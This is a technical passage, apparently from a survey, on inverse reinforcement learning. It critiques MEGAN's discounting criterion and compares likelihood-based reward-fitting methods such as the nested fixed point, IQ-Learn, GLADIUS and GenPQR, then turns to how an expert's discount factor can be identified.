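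Under the new weights, an agent can increase its return by delaying a reward it could take immediately. Suppose it can collect a reward of 1 once, at any step. A Bellman-optimal agent collects it at once, but under the geometric $\eta$ with $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that can count its steps should wait until step 98. This delay might be acceptable when the weights are used to compare behaviour with an expert's, but few people would want it in an agent's objective.

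### Two gaps in the theory

This example conflicts with Jarboui and Perchet's corollary that a Bellman-optimal policy is also optimal for every $\eta$. The earlier counterexample put all the weight on one later step, but the conflict doesn't require such an extreme $\eta$. The following calculation, which isn't in their paper, uses $\gamma = 0.9$ and a single choice between two actions. Action $a$ gives a reward of 0.95 immediately and ends the process, while action $b$ gives a reward of 1 one step later and then ends it. The weighting $\eta$ puts half its weight on step 0 and half on step 1.

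| | Value at step 0 | Value at step 1 | Ordinary return | Average under $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| $b$ | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

The Bellman-optimal policy takes $a$, while the best policy under $\eta$ takes $b$. Under the geometric $\eta$, $b$ also scores higher, at 0.18 versus 0.095 for $a$. The theorem also allows an entropy bonus, but a small one doesn't remove this mismatch. With a bonus of weight 0.01, the Bellman-optimal policy still takes $a$ more than 99% of the time.

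As before, the proof fails because it averages each policy's values over the states that policy reaches. Here, an agent that takes $a$ has finished by step 1, while one that takes $b$ is then in a state worth 1.

The corollary omits a term that appears in their own appendix, where they differentiate the new criterion for use in policy-gradient methods. This term accounts for how the policy changes the distribution of future states. In the example, let $p$ be the probability of choosing $b$. Starting from $p = 0$, raising $p$ changes the values at a rate of −0.025 and the distribution of states at a rate of +0.5. Only the omitted term favours $b$. They considered this term intractable and preferred value-based algorithms because of the corollary, so their choice of algorithm depends on the faulty step.

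The inverse part has a second problem. For a geometric $\eta$, they state that their method finds a policy whose visits, weighted by $u(n)$, match the expert's. As with ordinary occupancies, the proof requires the set of possible weighted visits to be convex, so the average of any two policies' weighted visits must also be the weighted visits of some policy. One example is an agent in a single state that can stay or leave for good, again with $\gamma = 0.9$.

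| | Visits if it leaves at once | Visits if it always stays | Average of the two | Share of "stay" in the average | Visits of a policy with that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights $\gamma^n$ | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 90.9% | 5.5 |
| Weights $(n+1)\gamma^n$ | 1 | 100 | 50.5 | 99.0% | 84 |

With ordinary discounting, a policy that stays 90.9% of the time has exactly the average visits. With the new weights, the only candidate is a policy that stays 99.0% of the time, but it makes 84 weighted visits, while the average is 50.5. No policy that depends only on the state achieves the average, so the set isn't convex. An observer can restore convexity by letting the learner choose between policies at random at the start of each run, as Abbeel and Ng do. The matching result may well hold in many cases, but the published proof doesn't establish it.

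If every step has positive weight, the weighted visits still determine the policy's action probabilities. As with ordinary occupancies, dividing the weighted visits to a state-action pair by the weighted visits to the state gives the probability of that action. Jarboui and Perchet prove this for general weights. A learner that depends only on the state and matches the expert's visits exactly therefore acts as the expert does in every state the expert visits, under both $\gamma^n$ and $u(n)$. The choice of weights matters only when imitation is imperfect, where it determines which mistakes the learner makes. Imitation can be imperfect because the recordings are few, the network is too small, the entropy bonus pulls the policy away from the expert's, or training stops early.

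### The MEGAN algorithm

Jarboui and Perchet turned the criterion into an algorithm called MEGAN, which differs from GAIL only in how it samples. In each round it does the following:

1. Collect runs from the current policy, and take recorded runs from the expert.
2. In each run, pick a random step $t$, draw a delay $k$ from $\eta$, and keep the state and action at step $t+k$.
3. Train the classifier to tell the expert's pairs from the learner's.
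4. Update the policy on the classifier's reward with soft actor-critic, a value-based method with an entropy bonus.

The extra draw in the second step takes almost no extra computation, so other methods built on GAIL could easily adopt it. But soft actor-critic searches for the policy with the best ordinary discounted values. Since the corollary is false, that policy may not be the best under $\eta$, and the reward and policy updates may be based on different weightings.

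The experiments tested MEGAN on three simulated bodies, Half-Cheetah, Hopper and the four-legged Ant, using expert recordings 500 steps long. The geometric distributions had parameters 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, where 0 is the same as GAIL and 1 means a uniform draw from the remaining steps. Each result is the average of three training runs with different random seeds. Scores were based on behaviour from the last 100 rounds of training, rather than on the best policy, to reward stability as well as peak performance.

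Their main score, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far two sets of samples differ in the averages of smooth functions. They report that it fell by 25% to 60% as the parameter rose from 0 to 1. The simulator's cumulative cost also fell by a factor of two to four on Ant and Half-Cheetah. It stayed about the same on Hopper, which they attribute to many different gaits having similar costs there. The same passage reports a threefold fall in discrepancy for Hopper. That is a 67% fall, outside the 25% to 60% range they give for all the experiments, so at least one of the figures needs correcting.

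### What the experiments tested

The improvement is large enough to be interesting, but the experiments didn't test the criticism of discounting. An algorithm of this kind has two discount factors. One sets the horizon of the policy update, and the other weights the visits that the classifier compares. Jarboui and Perchet set the second to 1 throughout, following common practice with finite recordings. Their GAIL baseline therefore drew steps uniformly from each recording, without favoring early ones.

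The table shows how much weight each scheme gives the first 100 steps, and therefore which of the two walking learners would score higher under it.

| Weighting | Share on the first 100 steps | Preferred learner |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 63% | Falls after 100 steps |
| Geometric $\eta$, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 27% | Recovers after 100 steps |
| GAIL as run, 500-step recordings | 20% | Recovers after 100 steps |
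| MEGAN as run, uniform $\eta$ | 2% | Recovers after 100 steps |

The experiments compare the last two rows. According to the criticism's reasoning, the baseline already had the right preference. MEGAN, as run in the experiments, goes further and puts about 85% of the weight on the second half of each recording.

Heavier weights on late steps may not explain the improvement either. The classifier receives only the pair at step $t+k$, not the starting step $t$, so $\eta$ can affect training only through the total weight on each step. Values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 move the sample forward by an average of a third of a step, one step and three steps, respectively. In a 500-step recording, shifts this small leave the weights nearly the same as GAIL's.

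Jarboui and Perchet also tried Poisson distributions, in which the delay clusters around a chosen number of steps. These worked best, and about as well as a uniform $\eta$, when the delay was close to the length of one movement cycle, which is about 10 steps for Ant, 25 for Half-Cheetah and 40 for Hopper. They interpret the cycle length as useful knowledge about the expert, whose movements repeat. But for Ant, a delay of about 10 steps only moves about 10 steps' worth of weight from the beginning of each recording to its end and leaves the rest nearly even. If that works as well as a uniform $\eta$, the benefit can't depend on a strong emphasis on the distant future. It may come from ignoring the first few steps after a reset, from the extra weight on the last few, or partly from chance, since there were only three seeds.

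MEGAN also beat GAIL on GAIL's own measure of mismatch. Jarboui and Perchet take this as evidence that the new criterion bridges the gap between return maximisation and Bellman optimality. But no method can beat one that fully minimises that measure, so the result means that GAIL's training stopped short of the minimum. MEGAN's sampling apparently made training more stable, which is a practical advantage separate from the one Jarboui and Perchet claim.

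In a further test, they varied the other discount factor, the one in the policy update, to see whether GAIL could catch up. It didn't at 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999. They attribute the poor result at 0.9 to a stronger short-term bias and the one at 0.999 to unstable value learning. This rules out one easy fix, but the classifier's weights stayed uniform in this test too.

In a robot-arm task with many possible targets, changing the weights wasn't enough, and MEGAN on its own did as poorly as GAIL. It did better than the demonstrations on the training targets only with an added generator that produces extra examples of the expert's near-future states.

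A direct test of whether discounting causes short-term mimicry would train the classifier with truly discounted visits, with uniform visits and with the weights $u(n)$, keeping everything else the same. It would need more than three seeds and separate measurements of the mismatch for early, middle and late steps. If discounting is the cause, the version with truly discounted visits should do best on the early steps and worst on the late ones.

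### Matching long-run frequencies

If only long-run behaviour matters, we can drop the discount and compare the long-run frequencies with which the expert and the learner visit each state. Under this measure, the learner that stumbles and recovers matches the expert perfectly. Zahavy and colleagues study apprenticeship learning for average reward, where the difficulty is sampling from those frequencies without knowing the mixing time.

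Zahavy and colleagues use a technique called coupling from the past. The program simulates copies of the process together, one from each possible state, starting at some time in the past. When two copies reach the same state, they merge and stay merged. If all of them have merged by the present, the starting state no longer matters, so the present state is an exact sample from the long-run frequencies. If they haven't, the program starts further back and reuses the random outcomes it has already drawn. Running the copies forward until they merge would be simpler but gives biased samples. In their two-state example, the copies can merge only in the left-hand state, so a forward run would always return that state, although the process spends a third of its time in the other one.

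One exact sample takes a number of steps on the order of the mixing time multiplied by the number of states. With 1,000 states and a mixing time of 100, that is about 100,000 steps. The method also needs a simulator that can start in any state. One of its two schemes requires two new expert trajectories in every round, so an observer with a fixed set of recordings can't use it.

Long-run frequencies also discard information that the discounted weights keep. Suppose an expert parks a car and then leaves it there. In the long run, the only state is "parked", so a learner that scrapes other cars while parking still matches the expert perfectly. The early steps matter most in a task like this, so an observer should give them most of the weight.

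## Fitting a reward with the Bellman equation as a constraint

Visit matching compares where the expert and the learner go. Maximum-likelihood IRL instead examines each recorded decision and chooses the reward that makes the expert's actions most probable. This requires a rule that turns a reward into action probabilities, and a Bellman equation is part of that rule.

### From a reward to predicted actions

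The usual rule is the softmax that Cao and colleagues assumed for experts who choose at random:

$$\pi_Q(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\lambda)},$$

where $\lambda$, their weight on entropy, is also called the temperature. At a low temperature the expert almost always takes the best action, and at a high one the choice is nearly random. Choices reveal only the ratio $Q/\lambda$, so researchers usually set $\lambda = 1$ and measure rewards in those units.

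The values have to be the ones that the reward implies for an expert who will keep choosing by the same rule. That condition is the soft Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a).$$

The soft Bellman equation replaces the maximum in the optimality equation with a smoother function. For two actions worth 1.386 and 0, the maximum is 1.386 and the soft value is $\ln(4+1) = 1.609$. The soft value always exceeds the maximum, by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the corresponding operator is a $\gamma$-contraction, so each reward has exactly one table of soft values and gives one set of predictions.

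Economists and computer scientists arrived at this model separately. In the economists' version, dynamic discrete choice, the expert receives the reward plus a random bonus for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. The bonuses are redrawn at every step and hidden from the observer. If they are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the expert chooses each action with exactly its softmax probability. The expected total for the chosen action is the log-sum-exp in the formula for $V$. The computer scientists' version replaces the random bonuses with the entropy bonus described earlier and leads to the same two formulas.

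Kang shows that the two versions coincide when the private bonuses have unit scale and average zero and the entropy has weight 1. The same reward and discount factor then produce the same values, policy and distribution of recordings, so recordings can't be used to tell the two accounts apart. They still have different practical implications. Under the economists' account, an expert who takes an apparently inferior action one time in five has a good private reason each time. A machine that always takes the action with the highest fitted value would ignore those reasons.

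### What the recorded actions determine

The objective is the log-likelihood of the recorded decisions $(s_i, a_i)$,

$$\max_r\ \sum_i \log \pi_Q(a_i \mid s_i) \quad \text{subject to the soft Bellman equation for } Q \text{ and } r.$$

Suppose the expert in the $s_0$/$x$ example chooses L 80% of the time in $s_0$ and R 20% of the time. Taking logarithms of the softmax rule gives

$$Q(s_0,\text{L}) - Q(s_0,\text{R}) = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.386 .$$

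With a difference of 0, each action has a probability of 50% and the average log-likelihood is −0.693 per decision. With a difference of 3, L has a probability of 95% and the average is −0.649. The average is highest, at −0.500, when the difference is 1.386. The recording determines only the difference between the values, because adding the same number to both cancels in the softmax. Values of 11.386 and 10 therefore fit as well as 1.386 and 0.

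The Bellman constraint can't settle the level if the reward is unrestricted, because some reward satisfies the equation for any table of values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives the simplest case, in which the reward is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities. Then $V$ is zero in every state, the soft Bellman equation holds, and the fit is perfect. The same construction works for any expert who takes every action with positive probability, however that expert really decides, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the choice rule is right. The constraint rules anything out only when the reward is also restricted, for example by a formula with two unknown coefficients or a known reward for some action.

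The likelihood is also closer to visit matching than it looks. Along any run, the discounted sum of $V(s_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})$ collapses to $V(s_0)$. Combining this with the soft Bellman equation gives

$$\sum_s \rho(s)V(s) - J(\pi_E; r) = -\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi_E}(s,a)\,\log \pi_Q(a \mid s).$$

The left side is the return shortfall with an entropy bonus that the previous section minimised, so minimising it is maximum likelihood with later decisions discounted. In that section's example, an expert who always chose L had a loss of 1.05 under the zero reward, so this reward gave L a probability of $e^{-1.05} \approx 0.35$. If some available reward predicts every action correctly, the weights make no difference. Otherwise they determine in which states a misfit matters most. The Bellman condition applies in every state, but the loss used to rank rewards is still an average over the states the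 expert visits.

### Choosing one reward

Economists usually fix the level by declaring that one action in each state, the anchor, has a known reward. For a bus company deciding when to replace engines, the anchor can be replacement, whose price the company knows. By the softmax rule, the anchor $a_s$ has value $V(s) + \log \pi(a_s \mid s)$. Inserting this into the soft Bellman equation gives

$$V(s) = r(s,a_s) - \log \pi(a_s \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a_s)\,V(s').$$

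Only $V$ is unknown in this equation, which is the ordinary Bellman equation for a policy that always takes the anchor action. It has one solution. The log-odds then give the values of the other actions, and the soft Bellman equation gives the rewards. Kang credits the result to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar.

The table applies three rules, with $\gamma = 0.9$, to the expert above, who also chooses "good" and "bad" equally often in $x$. All three rewards reproduce the behaviour exactly. The last column repeats the earlier prediction for an R that fails half the time.

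| Rule | L | R | "Good" and "bad" | Predicted frequency of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L and "bad" are worth 0 | 0 | −2.01 | 0 | 15% |
| L is worth 0, "bad" is worth −3 | 0 | 0.69 | −3 | 41% |
| Smallest squared rewards over the expert's visits | 0.23 | −0.93 | −0.93 | 22% |

Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction" because it does not rule out any behaviour. The choice of anchor does not affect the fit, but an observer who sets it to 0 when its true value is −3 will predict 15% instead of 41%.

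The observer's choice of rule does not affect how policies compare in the original environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that every reward that fits gives the same difference in return between any two policies, provided the transitions and $\gamma$ stay the same. In all three rows, taking R and then "good" earns 2.01 less than taking L. Using the logarithm of the expert's policy as the reward gives the same difference, so an observer who only needs this comparison can stop after estimating the expert's action probabilities.

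The same shifts cancel in predictions of how an expert will act after losing an option or being offered an extra payment for one. Without an anchor, for example, a shop can still predict how customers will respond to a coupon, as long as it can express the coupon's value in the units set by $\lambda$. It needs the anchor to predict how they will respond to a change in where their actions lead. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) therefore goes too far in claiming that counterfactual analysis is impossible when rewards are known only up to such shifts.

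### The nested fixed point

John Rust introduced the oldest of these methods in 1987, in a study of bus-engine replacement. The nested fixed point algorithm has two loops:

1. The outer loop proposes coefficients for the reward, such as the maintenance cost per unit of mileage and the cost of a new engine.
2. The inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for that reward by repeated sweeps.
3. The program computes the log-likelihood of the recorded decisions and returns to the first step with better coefficients.

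The method assumes that the formula for the reward is correct and that the observer knows the transition probabilities or can estimate them. Under these assumptions, according to Kang and colleagues, it finds the best coefficients overall, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ recorded decisions. For every reward the outer loop tries, the inner loop needs 270 sweeps through all the states to guarantee that its error falls a millionfold at $\gamma = 0.95$. This is easy for 20 mileages but impractical for ten state variables with 20 values each, which give about $10^{13}$ states.

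Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 that the observer can avoid the inner loop by reading value differences directly from choice frequencies, as in the $\ln 4$ calculation. Their method still needs estimated transition probabilities. Offline maximum-likelihood IRL, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2023, keeps both loops but allows neural networks. It fits a transition model to the recordings and penalises high values in states that the recordings don't cover. Its proof of global convergence applies only to rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

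### Making the values the unknown

In *IQ-Learn*, the program searches over action values instead of rewards. Its inverse soft Bellman operator is the earlier formula for turning values into a reward, with a soft value in place of the maximum:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V_Q(s'),$$

where $V_Q$ is the soft value computed from $Q$. The program can therefore adjust a single network for $Q$ and never has to solve a reinforcement learning problem for a proposed reward.

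Its objective is the expert's average reward under $r_Q$, minus the soft value of the start states, minus a penalty on large rewards. By the identity above, the first two terms together equal the discounted log-likelihood. Kang concludes that these terms do not determine the level of $Q$ in each state, and that only the penalty selects among the rewards that fit. The penalty favors small rewards, which are not necessarily what the expert wanted. The third row of the table shows what a very weak squared penalty would select.

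Kang and colleagues proposed a different objective, the negative log-likelihood plus the squared Bellman error at the anchor action. They minimise it with an algorithm called GLADIUS. The likelihood fixes the differences between the actions' Q-values, and the Bellman error fixes their level. Neither term contains an unknown reward, because the anchor action's reward is known.

The difficulty is that a recording shows only one next state for each decision. Suppose the anchor has no reward and leads with equal probability to states worth 0 and 2, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Its correct value is 0.9, but the observed targets are 0 and 1.8, so the squared error averages 0.81 even for the correct value. GLADIUS trains a second network, $\zeta(s,a)$, to predict the average value of the next state, which is 1 here. It then subtracts

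$$\gamma^2\big(V(s') - \zeta(s,a)\big)^2,$$

which also averages 0.81, and the excess disappears. The second network supplies the reward too, as $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\zeta(s,a)$, so the method never estimates transition probabilities.

### Global convergence and its conditions

Kang and colleagues prove that their loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla f(\theta)\|^2 \ge c\,\big[f(\theta) - f_{\min}\big] \quad \text{for some } c > 0.$$

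The gradient can be zero only where the loss is at its minimum, so gradient descent can't settle at a poor solution, as a policy-gradient method can. The error in $Q$, averaged over the expert's visits, has two parts. One shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$ in the best case analyzed, where $T$ is the number of gradient steps, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. The other shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$, where $N$ is the amount of data, so halving it takes four times as much data.

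The proof assumes that the network can represent the true values, and that changing its parameters can adjust the values at all the recorded states independently. The second assumption requires at least as many parameters as there are distinct values to fit. Kang and colleagues show that sufficiently wide networks satisfy it with high probability. But if every recorded state is different, an equally flexible second network can memorise each observed next value. The term that GLADIUS subtracts to remove bias is then zero, so the bias remains. The guarantee is therefore most convincing when the same states recur many times.

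### The bus-engine test

Kang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated version of Rust's problem with 20 mileage levels and $\gamma = 0.95$. Maintenance costs 1 per unit of mileage and a new engine costs 5. Each bus contributes 100 decisions. The table gives the average error of the estimated rewards as a percentage of the true ones. The nested fixed point and maximum-likelihood IRL were given the true transition probabilities and the correct formula for the reward, while the other methods were given neither.

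| Buses | Nested fixed point | Maximum-likelihood IRL | GLADIUS | *IQ-Learn* | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 114 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 113 | 72 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 119 | 46 |

GLADIUS surprisingly beats methods that start with the right formula, partly because of how the test weights the states. The error is averaged over recorded decisions, most of which occur at low mileage. In the estimates for 1,000 buses, the nested fixed point is off by about 1.2% at every mileage. GLADIUS is almost exact at mileage 1, which accounts for most of the maintenance decisions, and off by 6.4% at mileage 10, which never occurs in the sample. If mileages 1 to 10 counted equally, GLADIUS's average error would be 2.7%, more than twice that of the nested fixed point.

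The figures for *IQ-Learn* look very poor, since a reward of zero everywhere would give an error of 100%. Kang and colleagues attribute them to the method's values, which need not satisfy the Bellman equation. Kang's later lecture note suggests a better explanation. The values satisfy the equation for $r_Q$ by construction, but nothing makes $r_Q$ match the true reward at the anchor. The error stays the same from 50 buses to 5,000, as one would expect if the method settles on a different reward that produces the same behaviour. The test therefore shows that a penalty cannot replace an anchor, but it gives little evidence about how well *IQ-Learn* predicts actions.

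In a harder version, Kang and colleagues added up to 100 irrelevant variables to the state. With 1,000 buses, GLADIUS's error rose from 1.2% with two such variables to 11.4% with 100, which allow about $10^{130}$ possible states. The method is evidently good at ignoring irrelevant information, though the reward still depended only on mileage and the decision. The convergence theorem can't explain this success, because the training data contained about 80,000 states, nearly all different, and a network with two hidden layers of ten units has far too few parameters to change all their values independently.

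### A classifier and a few regressions

The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, called GenPQR, avoids joint optimisation altogether. It starts from the reward $\log \pi$, which already fits, and shifts it to meet the chosen normalisation. The normalisation can be an anchor, or more generally a known average reward $g(s)$ over actions drawn from a reference policy $\mu$. The steps are:

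1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action in each state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
2. Estimate the action values $Q$ of the policy $\mu$ under the reward $\log \pi - g$, by repeatedly fitting a regression to the reward plus $\gamma$ times the previous estimate.
3. Report $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s)Q(s,a') + g(s)$.

In the $s_0$/$x$ example, L and "bad" are the anchors, each worth 0. The logarithms of the action probabilities are −0.22 for L, −1.61 for R and −0.69 for each action in $x$. The value of R is $-1.61 - 0.9 \times 0.69 = -2.23$. Subtracting the value of L gives −2.01, as in the first row of the earlier table.

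The second step evaluates one fixed policy, so it involves no maximum or search for optimal behaviour. The error bound adds up the classifier and regression errors and multiplies them by factors that grow with $1/(1-\gamma)$ and with the mismatch between the reference policy and the data. The classifier's part also grows like $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is a lower limit on the true and estimated probability of any action. If the rarest action has a probability of 0.0001, that factor is 100. It is therefore hard to learn a reward from a nearly deterministic expert, even though such an expert is easy to imitate. If the classifier estimates a probability of 0.001 for an action whose true probability is 0.0001, the estimated value difference is wrong by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$.

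The experiments compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns values only from transitions in which the expert took the anchor action. With 200 trajectories and a rare anchor, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. When the number of actions rose to 40, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4 and GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. The simulated environment had deterministic transitions. The anchor's true reward was 0, so the experiments didn't test what happens when the normalisation is wrong.

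In a further experiment with 20 actions, the normalisation came from a separate sample that recorded states and noisy rewards but no actions. A regression on this sample can estimate the expert's average reward in each state. With 5,000 such trajectories, the error fell to 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with an anchor. With 100, there was no clear difference. A hospital might have such data if it recorded some patients' outcomes but not their treatments.

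*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* provides confidence intervals for estimates from flexible methods, such as the return of a proposed policy under the expert's inferred reward, or the value the expert could reach with fewer actions available. Neural network estimates often converge more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ trajectories, and plugging them into a formula carries their bias into the result. The method adds a correction based on how sensitive the result is to small errors in the estimated policy and transitions. After this type of correction, the remaining error typically depends on products of the original errors, so two errors of 0.1 contribute about 0.01.

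With enough data, the corrected estimate is approximately normally distributed around the true value, and no regular estimator has a smaller asymptotic variance under the same assumptions. The assumptions include a known discount factor, the softmax rule, and action probabilities and state densities that stay above some positive minimum. The intervals account only for sampling error, so they can be narrow but centered on the wrong value if the anchor is wrong.

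### Compared with visit matching

The practical gain is that an observer with nothing but a log of decisions can use several of these methods.

| Method | Runs the learner in the environment | Needs transition probabilities | Solves a control problem for each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Yes | No | No, it alternates updates |
| Nested fixed point | No | Yes | Yes |
| Offline maximum-likelihood IRL | No | Yes | Yes |
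| *IQ-Learn* | No | No | No |
| GLADIUS | No | No | No |
| GenPQR | No | No | No |

Avoiding trial runs matters in medicine or road traffic, where a half-trained policy could hurt someone. But running the learner lets GAIL penalise drift away from the expert's states, which the likelihood doesn't do. If the observer's aim is imitation, the extra work of finding a reward may not help. Kang and colleagues predicted that behavioural cloning would imitate better than their own method, GLADIUS, and reported that it consistently did. Their figures show this less clearly. On a simulated moon landing, GLADIUS scored higher with one or three expert recordings and cloning scored higher with seven, but the differences were well within the spread between episodes.

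None of the methods can recover rewards for states that the expert doesn't reach. A softmax expert eventually tries every action in the states it visits, so with enough data, the recordings will include the result of each action. In practice, an action with a probability of one in a million will be missing, and the network will estimate that action's reward by extrapolating.

The choice rule is harder to check, since with unrestricted rewards it can fit any behaviour, but it can still make implausible predictions. Suppose someone adds a second button that does exactly the same as L. Both buttons have the same value, so the rule predicts that the expert will choose L, its copy and R in the ratio 4:4:1, and R's share falls from 20% to 11%. A real expert would probably treat the two buttons as one option and keep choosing R 20% of the time. An observer who plans to predict behaviour with a different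 set of actions should therefore test the rule on recordings from before and after a similar change.

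## Setting the discount factor assumed for the expert

The reward-fitting methods described so far need a discount factor for the expert, and the observer usually has to assume one because the expert's actions alone rarely reveal $\gamma$. An impatient expert with large distant rewards can act exactly like a patient expert with small ones.

Suppose an expert takes a reward of 1 now instead of a reward of 2 five steps later. An observer who knows both rewards can conclude that $\gamma$ is below about 0.871, the threshold found earlier for a five-step delay. An observer who doesn't know the later reward and assumes $\gamma = 0.99$ will explain the choice equally well by concluding that the later reward is less than $1/0.99^5 \approx 1.052$.

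### Wrong predictions when delays change

The two explanations differ once the delay changes. Suppose the expert chooses by the softmax rule with a temperature of 0.2 and a true $\gamma$ of 0.8. The later reward is worth $2 \times 0.8^5 = 0.655$ at the time of the choice, and the expert waits for it 15% of the time. An observer who knows the temperature, the immediate reward and that the steps in between give no reward can recover the 0.655 from this frequency. The observer then infers a later reward of $0.655/\gamma^5$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor the observer assumes.

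| Assumed $\gamma$ | Inferred later reward | Predicted waiting, one-step delay | Predicted waiting, ten-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.90 | Nearly 100% | 1% |
| 0.8 (true) | 2.00 | 95% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 50% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 0.69 | 17% | 13% |

Every row reproduces the original 15% waiting rate. If the delay falls to one step, the expert will wait 95% of the time, but an observer who assumed a discount factor of 0.99 predicts 17%.

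The observer could also keep the later reward at 2 and explain the expert's impatience as a dislike of waiting. In general, if a reward $r$ explains an expert with discount factor $\gamma$, then for any other discount factor $\gamma'$ the reward

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + (\gamma - \gamma')\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

explains the same behaviour, because $r' + \gamma'\,\mathbb{E}[V]$ equals $r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V]$ and all the action values stay the same. At $\gamma' = 0.99$, the formula adds a cost to each step of waiting, which rises from 0.16 on the first step to 0.38 on the last.

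The single-expert theorem of Cao and colleagues holds at every discount factor $\gamma$, so no policy with positive action probabilities can rule out any value of $\gamma$. They note a similar result for dynamic discrete choice in Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 paper. An anchor action determines a single reward only after the observer has fixed $\gamma$. A different $\gamma$ gives a different reward that fits the policy just as well.

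### Restrictions that reveal the discount factor

An observer can learn $\gamma$ from something that changes the expert's future without changing the rewards, a condition economists call an exclusion restriction. In the example, suppose the observer also sees the expert choose when the same later reward is only one step away. From the choice frequencies, the observer infers present values of 0.655 for the five-step delay and 1.6 for the one-step delay. Their ratio is $\gamma^4 = 0.41$, so $\gamma = 0.8$ and the later reward must be 2.

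The calculation relies on the reward being the same at both delays. If the expert also dislikes the waiting itself, the estimate of $\gamma$ will be too low. Some restrictions also leave several candidates for $\gamma$. Action B from the discussion of Blackwell optimality gives 6 after one step and −8 after two. It is worth 1 at both $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, so an observer who learns that the expert values it at 1 can't tell which $\gamma$ is right.

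### Two experts with known discount factors

Observing a second expert with the same reward but a different discount factor can narrow down the possible rewards. In the $s_0$/$x$ example, an expert with $\gamma = 0.9$ chose R 20% of the time, which was consistent with three rewards, under which reaching $x$ had a value of 0, 2 or −2. Under these rewards, a second expert with $\gamma = 0.5$ would choose R 20%, 10% or 36% of the time, respectively. The log-odds of R for the two experts differ by $(0.9 - 0.5)\,v(x)$, so the observer can solve for $v(x)$.

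Measurement errors affect the estimate more when the discount factors are closer together. An error of 0.1 in the measured log-odds difference changes $v(x)$ by 0.25 when the gap is 0.4, and by 10 when the gap is 0.01. Cao and colleagues make the same point in terms of how well conditioned the equations are.

Cao and colleagues' theorem on two experts requires the two decision problems to differ enough, but their condition is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a test on a matrix. Each expert's policy gives a formula for the shared reward, and equating the two formulas gives

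$$v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} p_1(s' \mid s,a)v_1(s') - v_2(s) + \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} p_2(s' \mid s,a)v_2(s') = \lambda \log\frac{\pi_2(a \mid s)}{\pi_1(a \mid s)} .$$

This gives one linear equation for each state and action, with $2|S|$ unknown values. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so the equations can at best determine the reward up to a constant. They do so exactly when the coefficient matrix has rank $2|S| - 1$.

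If both experts act in the same environment, the condition is simpler. Consider the functions of the state whose expected value at the next step does not depend on the action, whatever the current state. The two discount factors identify the reward up to a constant only if all such functions are constant. The $s_0$/$x$ example fails this test because nothing leads back to $s_0$, so the observer can add the same amount to the rewards for L and R without affecting either expert. This ambiguity is harmless unless the environment changes so that $s_0$ can be reached again.

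Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on a grid of 100 cells in which the agent sometimes moves to a random neighbouring cell. They recovered the reward up to a constant from two experts with different discount factors, and from two experts with the same discount factor but different amounts of random movement.

In some environments, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. Suppose the state includes the weather, which no action can influence. Adding a bonus for sunny days to the reward changes no expert's behaviour, so no one can tell from recordings whether the bonus exists. For this reason, Rolland and colleagues could not identify the reward in a windy version of the grid with 400 states. Even so, four experts who had faced different winds were enough to predict optimal behaviour under new wind distributions, because the undetermined part of the reward didn't affect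 that behaviour.

Restricting the form of the reward also helps identify it. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that chooses its investment while productivity varies outside its control. With 400 states, the matrix needed a rank of 799 but had a rank of only 552. When they required the reward to be a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment, the two experts' behaviour determined the weights exactly.

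### Several experts with unknown discount factors

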